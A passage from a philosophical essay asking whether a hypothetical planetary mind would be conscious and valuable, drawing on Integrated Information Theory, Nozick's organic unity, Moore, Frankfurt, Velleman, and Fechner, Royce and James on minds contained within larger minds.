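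None of these predictions was about Φ itself. Ferrante and colleagues point out that a theory's supporters could change their minds about which brain areas matter and keep the mathematics. Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain, and Barrett and colleagues argue that nobody can with the present formulas. The formulas assume that a system's next state depends only on its present state, but in the usual models of a brain, the next state also depends on past states. Even without that problem, a system of 300 switches has about 10⁹⁰ possible cuts, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers instead use substitutes for Φ, such as the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Barrett and colleagues compare this to judging a country's standard of living by its GDP.

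In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Critics especially object to its implication that consciousness is almost everywhere. Barrett and colleagues reply that every account of consciousness looks implausible on close inspection. "Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for a theory whose supporters agreed to a public test, part of which it failed. But that test concerned human brains and did not test the mathematics behind IIT's claims about grids and computers. Other theories may be no better. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen doubt that any grand theory of consciousness has proved useful.

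### Could a planet be one mind?

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs about 0.1 second to cross half the Earth's circumference. That is a very short time for a human mind. Athletics officials disqualify a sprinter who leaves the blocks within a tenth of a second of the gun, because they assume nobody can react so fast. But a chip that performs three billion steps a second completes 300 million of them in that time. In a 1999 paper on "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets, Anders Sandberg treats such delays as one of the physical limits on very large minds.

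According to IIT, whether a planetary mind exists could depend on the signal delay. A system's integration depends on the length of the time step used to describe it, and the step that counts is the one that gives the highest value. Nothing in Madrid can affect anything in Auckland within a billionth of a second, so over that step, cutting the connection between them wouldn't reduce integration. Over a tenth of a second, the same cut might reduce it a great deal. But since minds can't overlap under IIT, the planet would be a single mind only if it was more integrated over the longer time step than any of its parts were over their own shorter ones. Making the local hardware faster and more tightly connected could therefore break the planetary mind up into many smaller ones.

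People who reject IIT still have to explain how one thought could span the planet. If a thought needed ten exchanges between opposite sides of the planet, it would take two seconds, however fast the chips were. A single planetary mind would therefore have to do its most unified thinking at roughly human speed.

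## The divided person and the undivided mind: is unity valuable?

A planetary mind could be a single subject of all its experiences and still have conflicting aims. If its aims never conflicted, though, a person torn between two loyalties might look badly made by comparison.

Jean-Paul Sartre described such a person in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, a lecture he gave in 1945. During the German occupation of France, a student came to him for advice. The Germans had killed the student's brother in 1940, and the student wanted to join the Free French in England. But his father was inclined to collaborate, and he was his mother's only remaining comfort. Staying would certainly help her, but if he left he might help nobody, since he could get stuck in a camp in Spain or spend the war filling in forms. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

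The student is torn only because he feels both loyalties himself. If he wanted only to fight and a surviving brother wanted only to stay, the brothers would disagree, but neither would be torn.

### Nozick's measure

Nozick, who invented the utility monster, also gave the best argument that the undivided mind is worth more. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, or how far it brings diverse material together into a whole.

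*The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2021) explains that Nozick started from how people already rank things. People tend to prefer paintings that unify many forms, colours and themes to monotonous ones. They rate Newton's theory above Kepler's because it explains more kinds of data. They also value humans more than worms, and humans are more complex and varied but still work as a whole. Nozick thought organic unity was the best explanation of all these rankings.

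Wang (2007), in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity*, explains that increasing either diversity or unity increases organic unity if the other stays the same. But diverse material is harder to unify, so adding variety can lower the unity. The parts must also fit together because of their differences, as the instruments in a string quartet do, rather than merely share a container, like a shoe and a violin in a suitcase.

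Nozick gave no formula, and more than one would fit what he said. The scores in this table are invented, and unity is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Diversity | Unity | Diversity × unity | Diversity × unity² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| A machine with a few simple aims | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The planetary mind | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Both formulas meet Nozick's conditions, but the student beats the simple machine on one and loses to it on the other. Wang reports Simon Hailwood's complaint that Nozick never explains in enough detail how unity and diversity are related, and the table shows why this matters. It doesn't matter for the planetary mind, which is far more diverse than the other two and at least as unified, and so comes first on any formula that fits. (A uniform grid of switches would do badly despite its high Φ, because its parts are all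 alike.)

Nozick didn't claim much precision for his measure of intrinsic value. He ranked people above animals, animals above plants and plants above rocks, but didn't expect the measure to favour Flaubert over Tolstoy. He would have been more than happy if it explained 90% of the differences in value, and he thought 60% would be a significant start.

He also thought we often can't compare things from different realms. The grooves of a record have the same structure as the music, but only the music has a high degree of organic unity, because the relations that unify sounds do little to unify a piece of plastic. So we couldn't learn how valuable the planetary mind was by inspecting its wiring. If its thoughts were strange enough, we might not be able to compare them with ours either.

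Even if we could, the student would keep all of his organic unity and lose only his place in the ranking. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Nozick thought that celebrating or caring for a valuable thing joins a person to it and so creates a further organic unity. On this view, the student might even gain from the existence of a greater mind, because it would give him one more thing worth admiring.

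### A thousand copies of Virgil

Leibniz had a similar idea more than two centuries earlier. In the *Monadology* (1714), he wrote that a world is as perfect as possible when it combines the greatest variety with the greatest order. He did not think order alone was enough, and in the *Theodicy* (1710) he remarked that someone with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil in his library would be poor in a way.

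Leibniz was judging whole worlds, and by his standard a world with both humans and a planetary mind could be better than one with two identical planetary minds, since the second mind would be as redundant as another copy of Virgil in a library. Humans with divided loyalties would add something that the machine lacks. But this is limited comfort for 8 billion people, because a few thousand might provide enough variety.

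### Moore's organic wholes

Nozick's organic unity is different from what G. E. Moore called an organic whole, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His best-known example is awareness of a beautiful object, which is very valuable even though the object unseen and bare awareness each have little value. If the parts are worth 1 each, the whole might be worth 20.

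Moore didn't claim that a more unified whole is a better one. A whole can even be worse than the sum of its parts. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, discusses a torturer who enjoys his victim's pain. If the pain is worth −10 and the torturer's pleasure would normally be worth 5, adding them gives −5. His enjoyment would then improve the situation, but most people think it makes things worse. They might value the whole at −20 instead of −5.

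*Two Kinds of Organic Unity* distinguishes two ways to reach such a figure. On the holistic interpretation, Moore's own, the pleasure is still worth 5, but the combination adds −15. On the conditionality interpretation, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the pleasure becomes bad because of what it is about, so its value changes from 5 to −10 and the combination adds nothing.

The difference matters if we treat humanity and the planetary mind as parts of one whole. On Moore's interpretation, the whole might be worth more or less than the sum of the two, but human experience would keep its value. On the conditionality interpretation, human experience could in principle lose value by becoming part of the whole, but someone who thinks it does would have to explain why. The torturer's pleasure is bad because it is pleasure in another person's pain, while the student's love for his mother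 has nothing to do with the machine.

*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle, which many philosophers think is fundamental to ethics. Without the principle, we would add the value of human experience to the machine's, and human experience would be worth as much as it was before.

Moore's principle also leaves open whether the student's conflict is bad. If each of his loyalties is worth 5, the two together might be worth 3 because they get in each other's way, or 12 because only a generous person would have both.

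### Paintings and people

Boston Review's piece on Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* is "far from persuaded" that all value is rooted in organic unity, but admits that it is hard to think of a serious objection. There are at least some good objections when the theory is applied to minds.

A person may not matter for the same reasons that a painting or a theory is good. We value a theory that unifies many facts because it helps us understand them, but that isn't why we value a person. The ranking of living things is weak evidence too. Humans are more complex than worms, but they can also love one another and dread their own deaths. If those capacities were what mattered, people would still rank humans above worms. Philosophical Disquisitions adds that Nozick offers little evidence that people's rankings follow organic unity.

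Misery can also unify a mind. After a long marriage, a widow may find that every street, song and meal reminds her of her husband. Her grief unifies very diverse material, and it would be easier to bear if some of her life did not remind her of him. A planetary mind in the same condition might have the highest degree of organic unity on Earth, and making it more unified would only take away its distractions. Nozick could reply that he never said only organic unity had value, and that pleasure might have value too. But then something outside his theory would determine whether this mind's existence was wonderful or terrible.

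The theory may also imply that people with more inner harmony are worth more. If the student had a friend who left for England without a thought for anyone at home, the friend's aims would be more unified, but few people would say that he was worth more. Philosophical Disquisitions rejects the idea that some human lives are worth more than others, but doubts that everyone is equally good at unifying diverse elements. Nozick could say that his measure is too coarse to separate the student from his friend, as with Flaubert and Tolstoy. But that reply doesn't cover larger differences. A psychotic patient whose thoughts are disconnected is far less unified than the student, and no decent doctor would give her less morphine for that reason.

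Nozick hoped the theory would help explain why anyone should be moral. He thought immorality makes people's lives less valuable, even if they never feel the loss. But suppose one man collaborates with the occupiers without any misgivings, and another does the same but lies awake over it. The second seems the better man, even though his life is less unified.

In his later work on ethics, Nozick moved from organic unity to an account that emphasised evolution. When Sanchez asked him about the change in *An Interview with Robert Nozick* (2001), he answered that progress in philosophy is hard, and that he preferred trying a new angle to adding wrinkles to an old idea that hadn't quite worked. He was explaining his method and did not retract the earlier account.

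### A city with only one loyalty

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that nothing is better for a city than what makes it one. When a man hurts his finger, the whole man feels the pain, and in the best city everyone would share a citizen's joys and losses in the same way. To achieve this, the ruling class would have no private families, and parents and children would not know they were related. Plato similarly describes a just person as someone whose reason, spirit and appetite work together, so that she becomes one person instead of many.

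The student's problem couldn't arise among Plato's rulers, because Plato removes one of the two loyalties that cause it. None of them would know which woman was his mother, so none could be torn between her and the city.

Aristotle argues in the *Politics* that a city can become so unified that it stops being a city. A city needs different kinds of people, since a farmer and a doctor can help each other in ways that two doctors can't. As it becomes more unified, it turns into something like a household and then a single person. Aristotle compares this to reducing a harmony to a unison. He also predicts that people who regarded every child as their own would hardly care about any of them, because their affection would be diluted like a little sweet wine in a great deal of water.

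Aristotle's main objection doesn't carry over to minds. He thinks an over-unified city would turn into a single person, but a mind that becomes more unified is still a mind. He also says that a city can't be happy unless at least some of its citizens are, whereas a number can be even when its parts are odd, as 4 is the sum of 1 and 3. But aims can't be happy or unhappy, so a woman who gives up the violin to study medicine doesn't wrong a part of herself the way a city wrongs a citizen it sacrifices. Aristotle even praises inner agreement in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says that good people are of one mind with themselves and bad people are not.

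The comparison with music does carry over, since a mind with only one aim can't have conflicting aims, just as a single note can't clash with itself. We therefore need to know why the planetary mind's aims never conflict. If it cares about as many things as the student does and has found a way to fit them together, it has achieved something, but if it has never loved anyone in particular, it has avoided the student's problem in the same way as Plato's rulers.

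### Frankfurt and Velleman on a divided will

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people have a reason to want to be undivided. His ideal was wholeheartedness, which a person can have despite conflicting desires. In his view, a smoker who craves a cigarette is wholehearted if he is fully committed to quitting and regards the craving as foreign to him. He is ambivalent only if he can't settle whether he wants to act on the craving or on his desire to quit.

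By this standard, the student could feel strongly pulled towards his mother throughout the journey to England and still be wholehearted, as long as he had settled that he wanted to go. He is ambivalent when he asks Sartre for advice because he has not yet settled this.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt treats ambivalence as a disease of the will. An ambivalent person undermines himself, because part of him opposes whatever he does. Sartre's student might set out for England, turn back at the Spanish border, and end up helping neither his mother nor the Free French. This is a good practical argument for unity, and it would apply to a planetary mind as much as to a person.

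But it doesn't show that an undivided mind is worth more. Frankfurt says in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that a person can be both wholehearted and thoroughly wicked. He ends the book by advising readers who can't be wholehearted to keep their sense of humour, which suggests he doesn't think a person's worth depends on being wholehearted.

J. David Velleman, in *Identification and Identity* (2002), doubts that wholeheartedness is healthy. His example is Sigmund Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father and suffered from tormenting obsessions. Velleman thinks the patient was ill because he tried not to be divided, whereas Frankfurt's theory suggests that the division itself made him ill. The patient had repressed his hatred to keep it from affecting his love, and Velleman thinks he would have done better to let the two feelings mix, as they do in most families. Velleman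 suspects that people admire wholeheartedness partly because they fear their own inner conflicts and wish they were gone.

One of Freud's patients is weak evidence about people in general, especially since later writers have disputed Freud's account of the case. Frankfurt could also reply that a person can reject a feeling while admitting to himself that he has it. Velleman's argument is still a fair warning to the student. He could become wholehearted by persuading himself that his mother had never really needed him, but his unity would then depend on self-deception.

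### When it is right to be torn

Some philosophers go further and argue that inner conflict can be the correct response to a situation. If the student's mother and the liberation of France both matter, someone who sees this clearly will care about both and feel torn when he can't serve both. A person who felt no pull towards one of them would have missed its importance.

Bernard Williams gave an argument for this in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). When a man discovers that two of his beliefs contradict each other, he learns that at least one of them is false, and once he gives it up, he has nothing left to regret. But when two of his desires conflict and he acts on one, the other may survive as regret for what he missed. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. If the student goes to England, his mother still had a claim on him, and he may rightly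 feel that he has let her down even if he made the better choice.

In *Standing for Something* (1995), Cheshire Calhoun discusses a lasting conflict that the philosopher María Lugones had written about. Lugones was both Latina and a lesbian, and each community had values that left little room for the other part of her life. Calhoun argues that a person in this position may show more integrity by staying ambivalent than by choosing one side, because she has good reasons to stand by both.

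Frankfurt could reply to Williams that the student can decide firmly, go to England, and grieve for what he left behind without being ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense. Williams shows that it can be fitting to feel the pull of both loyalties, but not that it is good to remain undecided. Calhoun's example is a better defence of lasting ambivalence, because Lugones could go on belonging to both communities, with some sacrifice, while the student had to either leave for England or stay.

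These arguments assume there are several basic values, which seems likely. Hurka thinks there is an immense variety of plausible intrinsic values and finds it hard to see how they could all reduce to one. Wang reports that even Nozick allowed that some values might be impossible to unify tightly, leaving "ineradicable conflicts". According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Nozick's theory allows only a milder pluralism, in which values differ but a person could satisfy them all in ideal circumstances.

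On the milder view, the planetary mind might be harmonious because of its circumstances. It could keep the student's mother company in France and work for the Free French in London on the same afternoon. The student is torn because he has only one body, which isn't a defect in what he cares about. A rich woman who never has to choose between food and medicine isn't more virtuous than a poor woman who does.

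The planetary mind would still have limits. Suppose it doesn't have enough power both to heat a hospital and to finish a proof it has worked on for a century. If it cares about both, it will have to give up something it cares about. If it gives the power to the hospital and feels no loss, either it never cared much about the proof or it can stop caring whenever this is convenient. An administrator might want to be able to stop caring at will, but we wouldn't want a friend who could do so.

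### What conflict costs

The student's conflict could make his life go worse. Hurka reports that many writers give special value to achievements that extend over time and depend on many smaller goals, such as carrying out a plan for one's whole life. If the student spends the war changing his mind, he will have fewer achievements of this kind. But people can build on their conflicts. Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that a success does more for a life when it grows out of an earlier misfortune than when it comes as a windfall. If the student later helps other families that the war has split, the worst months of his youth will be part of something worthwhile. A conflict that stopped him from doing anything would damage his life, but many conflicts don't stop people from acting.

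Some people think that only experiences affect how well a life goes. Kraut (2024) calls this view "experientialism" and distinguishes it from hedonism, because it allows experiences to be good in ways other than being pleasant. An experientialist would judge the student's conflict by how it feels to him. It is surely painful, and the pain is bad for him, but the same pain would be just as bad if it came from a toothache, which involves no conflict of aims. The conflict also doesn't make his other experiences worth less. An evening spent laughing with his mother is no less good because part of him wants to be in London.

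The pain of being torn may also have some value that a toothache lacks. Hurka describes a view on which virtue consists in caring in the right way about other goods and evils, so it is good to be pained by someone else's suffering. If that is right, the student's distress at leaving his mother is bad for him but also a good response to her, and his untroubled friend is not a better son for being spared it.

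So conflict lowers the value of a life or an experience only when it hurts or gets in the way of something worthwhile. A planetary mind with no inner conflict would avoid those harms, and its well-being of 4 × 10¹³ already includes whatever it gains by avoiding them. Ranking it even higher for being undivided would count the same advantage twice.

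## Two brains joined into one: what happens to minds inside a larger mind

So far, we have assumed that the planetary mind exists alongside human minds. If it absorbed them instead, there might be no human experience left to compare with its own.

Christof Koch, who foresaw a planetary Übermind, has also imagined how one mind could absorb others. Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment…* transcribes a 2025 debate in which he imagines adding 200 million nerve fibres between his brain and that of the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, about as many as connect the two halves of a single brain. At first he would still be Koch, but he would see through Egnor's eyes, as if through augmented-reality glasses. Once the number of fibres passed a threshold, both men would disappear, and a single new mind would have two mouths, four arms and four legs. Koch writes in his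 book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, as quoted by GeekWire, that "our death coincides with the birth of a new amalgamated über-mind".

### Why only one mind would be left

Koch bases this prediction on a rule in IIT called the exclusion postulate. Under this rule, when systems share parts, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. The rule applies here because all the neurons in Koch's brain also belong to the joined pair of brains.

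The figures in this table are invented. While the bridge is thin, the pair's weakest cut runs between the two men.

| Bridge between the brains | Φ of each brain | Φ of the pair | Who is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | Koch and Egnor |
| Thin | 10 | 4 | Koch and Egnor, who share some sights |
| Thick | 10 | 9.9 | Koch and Egnor, who share many sights |
| Slightly thicker | 10 | 10.1 | One new mind |

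Tononi and Koch make the same prediction in reverse. If doctors gradually weakened the connection between the halves of one brain, at some point a tiny change would split a single experience into two. They think experience splits this way in split-brain patients after surgeons cut the connection, though researchers still dispute whether these patients have two minds.

Tononi and Koch argue for exclusion partly on the grounds that experience has definite borders. In an interview in organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Koch points out that he never feels his blood pressure, and that he doesn't experience the left and right sides of a scene separately. They also argue that if a neuron's effects already contribute to one conscious system, letting them contribute to an overlapping one would count the same effects twice.

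*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) explains that earlier versions of the theory allowed conscious systems to overlap, and that Tononi added the rule against this only in the third version. It also points out that the postulate does not resolve ties for the highest Φ between overlapping systems. In the table, a tie would occur if the pair scored exactly 10.

Joining a greater mind in this way would end human experience rather than make it less valuable. Suppose everyone in the running example joined the planetary mind halfway through life, so that each person's lifetime well-being was 25 instead of 50. Humanity would lose 2 × 10¹¹ units of well-being. On the total view, the merger would still be an improvement if it raised the machine's well-being by more than 0.5%, but the loss to people would be real.

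"Death" may be too strong a word if the merger can be reversed. If surgeons later removed the bridge, Koch's brain would again have the highest Φ of any system that included it, and it would presumably still hold his memories. He might feel as if he had woken from an anaesthetic. A permanent merger would be more like death, unless a person can survive by becoming part of a larger mind, as a child survives by becoming an adult.

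### Parts and neighbours

For any of this to happen, people would have to be causally integrated parts of the larger system. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* identifies conscious systems by finding the set of units with the highest integrated information (Φ), then repeating the search among the units that remain. A planetary mind made only of chips shares no parts with a woman's brain, so both could be conscious even if the machine's Φ were a million times higher than hers.

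Using the machine wouldn't make her part of it either. Tononi and Koch note that the retina affects what people see and nerve cells in the spinal cord carry out their decisions, yet both can lie outside the conscious system. Similarly, *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) explains that the brain almost certainly integrates information with the rest of the body, but if a region of the brain is more integrated than the brain and body together, consciousness belongs only to that region. Even if she consulted the planetary mind all day, she might affect its experience no more directly than a retina affects a person's. Koch compares having a computer implant to having a search engine in one's head, which is far from merging with another mind.

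Connecting two brains directly may not be enough to merge their minds. In reply to Koch, Egnor cited Krista and Tatiana Hogan as a natural version of the experiment. They are Canadian twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus, a relay deep inside the brain. Each can partly see through the other's eyes and feel touches on the other's skin, yet they have different personalities and sometimes quarrel. Egnor concludes that the intellect is immaterial. Koch answers that each twin has her own pair of cortical hemispheres, so he would not expect a single mind. This meets Egnor's objection, but it also means that the twins don't show whether a thicker connection would produce a single mind.

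IIT's exclusion postulate can also rule out a greater mind. If each person's brain has a higher Φ than humanity as a whole, people stay conscious and humanity has no mind of its own. Teilhard hoped that people would keep their own consciousness inside a planetary one. According to IIT, this is impossible if the physical system that produces the planetary consciousness includes their conscious brain regions.

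### The United States and the last ballot measure

Schwitzgebel thinks materialists should accept that minds can contain other minds. Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent* summarises Schwitzgebel's 2015 argument that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true.

Most materialists think rabbits are conscious because of how their brains are organised, so they should also accept that intelligent aliens could be conscious, even if their thinking organs were spread throughout their bodies. If these aliens could detach their limbs without interrupting the signals between limbs and body, they would function as before, and it would be arbitrary to say they had lost consciousness. A conscious being can therefore have separate parts. The United States is made up of hundreds of millions of people who exchange information, keep track of the country's condition and respond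 to what happens around it. Schwitzgebel concludes that the country probably has experiences of its own, in addition to those of its citizens.

Someone who finds this absurd could reject materialism or look for a stricter materialist theory. IIT is stricter because of its exclusion postulate, but Schwitzgebel thinks the postulate has worse consequences. He imagines adding measures to a ballot until the electorate as a whole integrates more information than any voter's brain. If the postulate is true, the measure that crosses this threshold makes every voter unconscious, even though they all keep voting.

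A normal election probably wouldn't do this, because votes travel one way, from the voters to the count, and one-way systems have little or no Φ. Schwitzgebel could fix the example by letting the results continually affect the voters, and the sudden loss of consciousness would then be just as strange. But Tononi and Koch already accept sudden changes of this kind, so the example only makes this strange consequence of their view clearer.

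He also asks why Tononi, who already attributes a little experience to very simple devices, should resist group consciousness at all. Kramer similarly argues that if a camera has a little consciousness, as Tononi once accepted, it is odd for the camera to lose that consciousness when an engineer installs it as the eye of a conscious robot.

### Unconscious without changing

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues that the exclusion postulate makes consciousness depend on a mere comparison between systems. Having the highest Φ is like being the most attractive person at a party, since you can lose that status when someone else arrives, even though you haven't changed.

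He supports this with an argument about duplicates. The conscious region of a woman's brain contains a slightly smaller region which, by exclusion, isn't conscious in its own right. Suppose an engineer built an exact copy of the smaller region in a laboratory, with a simple device that sent it the same signals at the same moments as the original receives from its neighbours. The copy would be conscious, because it wouldn't be part of anything with a higher Φ. The two would be physically identical and do exactly the same things, but only the copy would feel anything in its own right.

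Something similar could happen to a whole person. Blackmon imagines neuroscientists who embed a woman's brain in a system with a higher Φ while keeping her neurons firing exactly as they otherwise would. If IIT is right, she would still complain of toothache but would no longer feel it. Kahane's argument about pain depends on the surroundings not changing the feeling. Under IIT, the surroundings could determine whether there is any feeling, though a pain that does exist would still be just as bad.

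The postulate also seems to let people infer too much from a toothache. A woman who knows that she is in pain could conclude that no larger system containing her has a higher Φ than she does, and so be certain that no planetary mind had absorbed her. But if one had, she might still say that she was in pain.

Mørch (2019) argues in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* that this problem isn't unique to IIT. As Blackmon explains her view, three plausible claims can't all be true: consciousness is intrinsic, conscious systems never overlap, and consciousness consists of more basic properties. She would give up the third. Blackmon replies that even if Φ only causes consciousness, the woman's brain region and its duplicate still differ, so he would allow conscious systems to overlap.

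Blackmon's evidence comes partly from medicine. Before some brain operations, doctors put one half of the brain to sleep at a time to locate language and memory. One patient said that when he looked at an object while his left half was asleep, every word seemed to be on the tip of his tongue. Blackmon asks which part of the brain noticed the change. The left half was asleep, so it was presumably some region outside it. But that region could only notice the loss if it had been conscious beforehand, when it was part of a larger conscious system. If so, two conscious systems overlapped before the left half was put to sleep.

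Tononi instead proposes that consciousness shrinks into the half of the brain that is still awake and expands again afterwards. Blackmon objects that the awake half would then either have false memories or remember what it was like to be a different conscious thing. This objection is less troubling if the subject is a person rather than a region of the brain. A person could notice losing part of their experience even if the half still awake had never been conscious on its own, so the patient's report fits both accounts.

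Blackmon's reply to the argument from definite borders is stronger. Many overlapping minds in one head could each look inward and find "nobody here but me". Kramer similarly argues that one subject's experience can have definite contents while another subject has a different, equally definite experience. Introspection may show a woman that she has one field of view, but it can't rule out that part of her brain, or a larger mind that includes her, has another.

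Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, disagrees with Blackmon but notes that philosophers have mostly dismissed overlap as counterintuitive and seldom argued against it. This matters because people may find a mind made of minds implausible simply because they have never met one.

### Boards, tennis partners and platoons

Whether existing groups have minds is a separate question. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that companies, courts and states can be agents, because they represent the world, have goals and act on them. They can even be aware of facts, as when a police force knows where a suspect lives. But he doubts that they feel anything, and gives three reasons for thinking their Φ is low:

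- Large organisations tend to consist of departments that depend more on their own staff than on one another.
- A board of directors would still function fairly well if somebody replaced one member with a random process.
- People do much of a group's information processing in their own heads.

The exclusion postulate gives him a further reason to reject group consciousness, since each member's brain probably has a higher Φ than the group. But he thinks the case against it is good enough without the postulate.

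Kramer replies that List's reasons fit some groups better than others. If someone replaced one player in a doubles pair with a machine that moved at random, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples divide up what they remember, so one knows the birthdays and the other knows where the passports are. Soldiers in a platoon tell one another what they see, and the platoon can act on information that no single soldier had.

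These examples show that groups can do things their members can't do alone, but not that groups have a high Φ. The tennis players depend on each other's movements, yet far more happens within each player's brain than between them. Kramer says the relevant information is whatever matters to the group's task, but Tononi's formula includes all the causal connections among a system's parts, whatever they're used for. Kramer has described a possible theory of group consciousness, but it isn't quite IIT.

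It is still a useful account of what such a mind might be like. A company might be conscious only during working hours. A platoon might see and hear but have no sense of touch, because soldiers don't need to share what their boots feel like. If one soldier hears a bang and another hears nothing, the platoon would probably hear the bang, because it has to respond.

List concludes that if only conscious beings matter for their own sake, a company can have rights only to the extent that those rights serve individuals. An oil company could be responsible for a spill and still have no free-speech rights of its own to weigh against citizens' interests. By the same reasoning, a worldwide network of people and machines that had no experiences of its own wouldn't diminish its members' claims, however intelligently it behaved. But if the network did have experiences, List's argument would no longer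 justify ranking its interests below theirs.

### Fechner, Royce and James

Long before anyone defined Φ, several philosophers thought that lesser minds could survive within a greater one. Gustav Fechner, a German physicist who helped found experimental psychology, thought people were sense organs of the Earth's soul. A person can compare what she sees with what she hears, although her eyes can't detect sound and her ears can't detect light. Fechner thought the Earth similarly combined the experiences of its inhabitants without their knowing it.

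Fechner also thought, as Koch does, that minds join at a threshold. In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), he pictured individual minds as the crests of waves, which look separate because the water between them lies below the threshold of consciousness. A higher mind has a lower threshold, so the crests belong to one continuous wave. In Fechner's picture, the individual minds still exist within the larger one, unlike the minds of Koch's two joined brains.

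Fechner thought that a finite mind keeps its own experience as part of the Earth's. When a person died, he thought, it was as if an eye of the Earth had closed, but the Earth kept her memories and went on connecting them with others. This preserves much of what she knew and loved, but it is less clear that it preserves her, because a widow can also remember her husband in detail after his death.

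The American philosopher Josiah Royce believed in a mind that included everything, which he called the Absolute. One of his arguments, in *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy* (1885), starts from error. A woman can be mistaken about her neighbour only if her thought is about the real neighbour and fails to match him. But her mind contains only her idea of him. Royce concluded that a larger mind must contain both the idea and the neighbour, and that a mind that could do this for every possible error would know everything. Most philosophers today would give a simpler explanation of why her idea is about her neighbour, such as that she has met him.

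In Royce's view, a human life is a fragment that only the Absolute sees completed. The Absolute takes in the whole of time at once, as a listener takes in a phrase of music, and each person contributes something to it that nobody else could. Royce thought the Absolute shares people's suffering. In an essay on the Book of Job, he wrote that "your sufferings are God's sufferings", and that God overcomes them as part of a perfect life.

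Royce's Harvard colleague William James was not satisfied with this. In *Pragmatism* (1907), he repeated a newspaper story about John Corcoran, a clerk who had lost his job through illness. Corcoran's wife and six children had no food, and their landlord had ordered them out. He found work shovelling snow but was too weak to continue, and the next day he killed himself. Royce had written that evils in time are a condition of the perfection of eternity. Even if this is true and God felt all of Corcoran's despair, Corcoran experienced only that despair and not the perfect whole that God experienced.

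James had once denied that minds could combine at all. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. No matter how closely the men stand together or how hard each thinks of his word, nobody thinks the whole sentence. Tononi and Koch count it in IIT's favour that the theory offers an answer to this puzzle. Their answer would be that the men don't form a single conscious system unless something integrates their brains more tightly than each brain is integrated by itself.

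By the time of *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), James had changed his mind and accepted that an experience could be itself and also part of a wider one, though he admitted that he had to give up ordinary logic to do so. He devoted a lecture to Fechner, whom he admired for describing the Earth's soul in vivid detail when other philosophers offered only an abstract Absolute. James suggested that people might be to a higher mind what cats and dogs in our libraries are to us, seeing the books and hearing the conversation without any idea what they mean.

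But James refused to believe in a mind that included everything. He thought that even the greatest mind probably had something outside it, and so was finite. Such a mind would not be responsible for all evil, and people could help it achieve things it couldn't be certain of achieving alone. He compared a universe with such a mind to a federal republic rather than an empire. A human mind in that universe is more than a fragment or organ of something larger, because what it does can still affect how things turn out.

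A planetary mind is much closer to what James envisioned than to Royce's Absolute, because it is vast but finite. Even if it included every human being, most of the universe would still lie outside it.

### One toothache and two sufferers

James also noticed a difficulty for anyone who thinks a greater mind shares our experiences. A woman who finds a lump is frightened because she doesn't know whether it is cancer. An all-knowing mind that includes her knows about her fear, but it also knows whether the lump is cancer, so it can't be frightened in the same way.

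Kramer discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Sam Coleman. Suppose one person sees only red and another sees only blue. A mind that saw both colours together would not have either person's experience, because each of them sees one colour alone. Luke Roelofs replies that once two minds are connected, each person's experience could change to fit with the other's. This may be true, but if an experience has to change before the greater mind can share it, the original experience is gone. If the original stays as it was and the greater mind has an altered version, there are two experiences.

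The value of being part of a greater mind depends on which of these things happens. Suppose a woman has a toothache with a badness of 10:

- If she merges with the greater mind as Koch describes, her toothache ends because her experience does. The greater mind might feel one in its place.
- If the greater mind has its own equally bad toothache because of hers, there are two pains, with a total badness of 20, as in the case of the duplicated brain.
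- If both have literally the same toothache, there is one pain and two sufferers.

In this last case, it is hard to say whether counting 20 would count the pain twice. Someone who thinks pain is bad only because of how it feels should count 10, since there is only one feeling. But suppose the Hogan twins shared a toothache, and a dentist could treat either the twins or a stranger in equal pain. Many people would probably favour the twins because two girls would get relief.

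Counting every sufferer has absurd results if minds overlap as freely as Blackmon suggests. A system of 10 parts contains 1,013 different groups of two or more parts, and a system of 11 contains 2,036. If every such group were a subject, adding one part would roughly double the number of sufferers. A woman's headache would then become about twice as bad if she grew one more neuron. A better reason to count the twins separately is that they have different memories, plans and friendships, while two regions of one brain that differ by a single neuron have almost everything in common.

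Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, argue that the number of conscious subjects need not be a whole number. If they are right, a woman and the greater mind she belongs to might count as between one and two subjects, depending on how much of their lives they shared. If a toothache counts for 10 when one subject feels it, a toothache they shared might count for more than 10 but less than 20.

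The same problem arises in the running example. If the planetary mind contained everyone's experiences and its 4 × 10¹³ units of well-being already included them, adding humanity's 4 × 10¹¹ would count them twice. The world's total would be 4 × 10¹³, and human well-being would make up 1% of the machine's.

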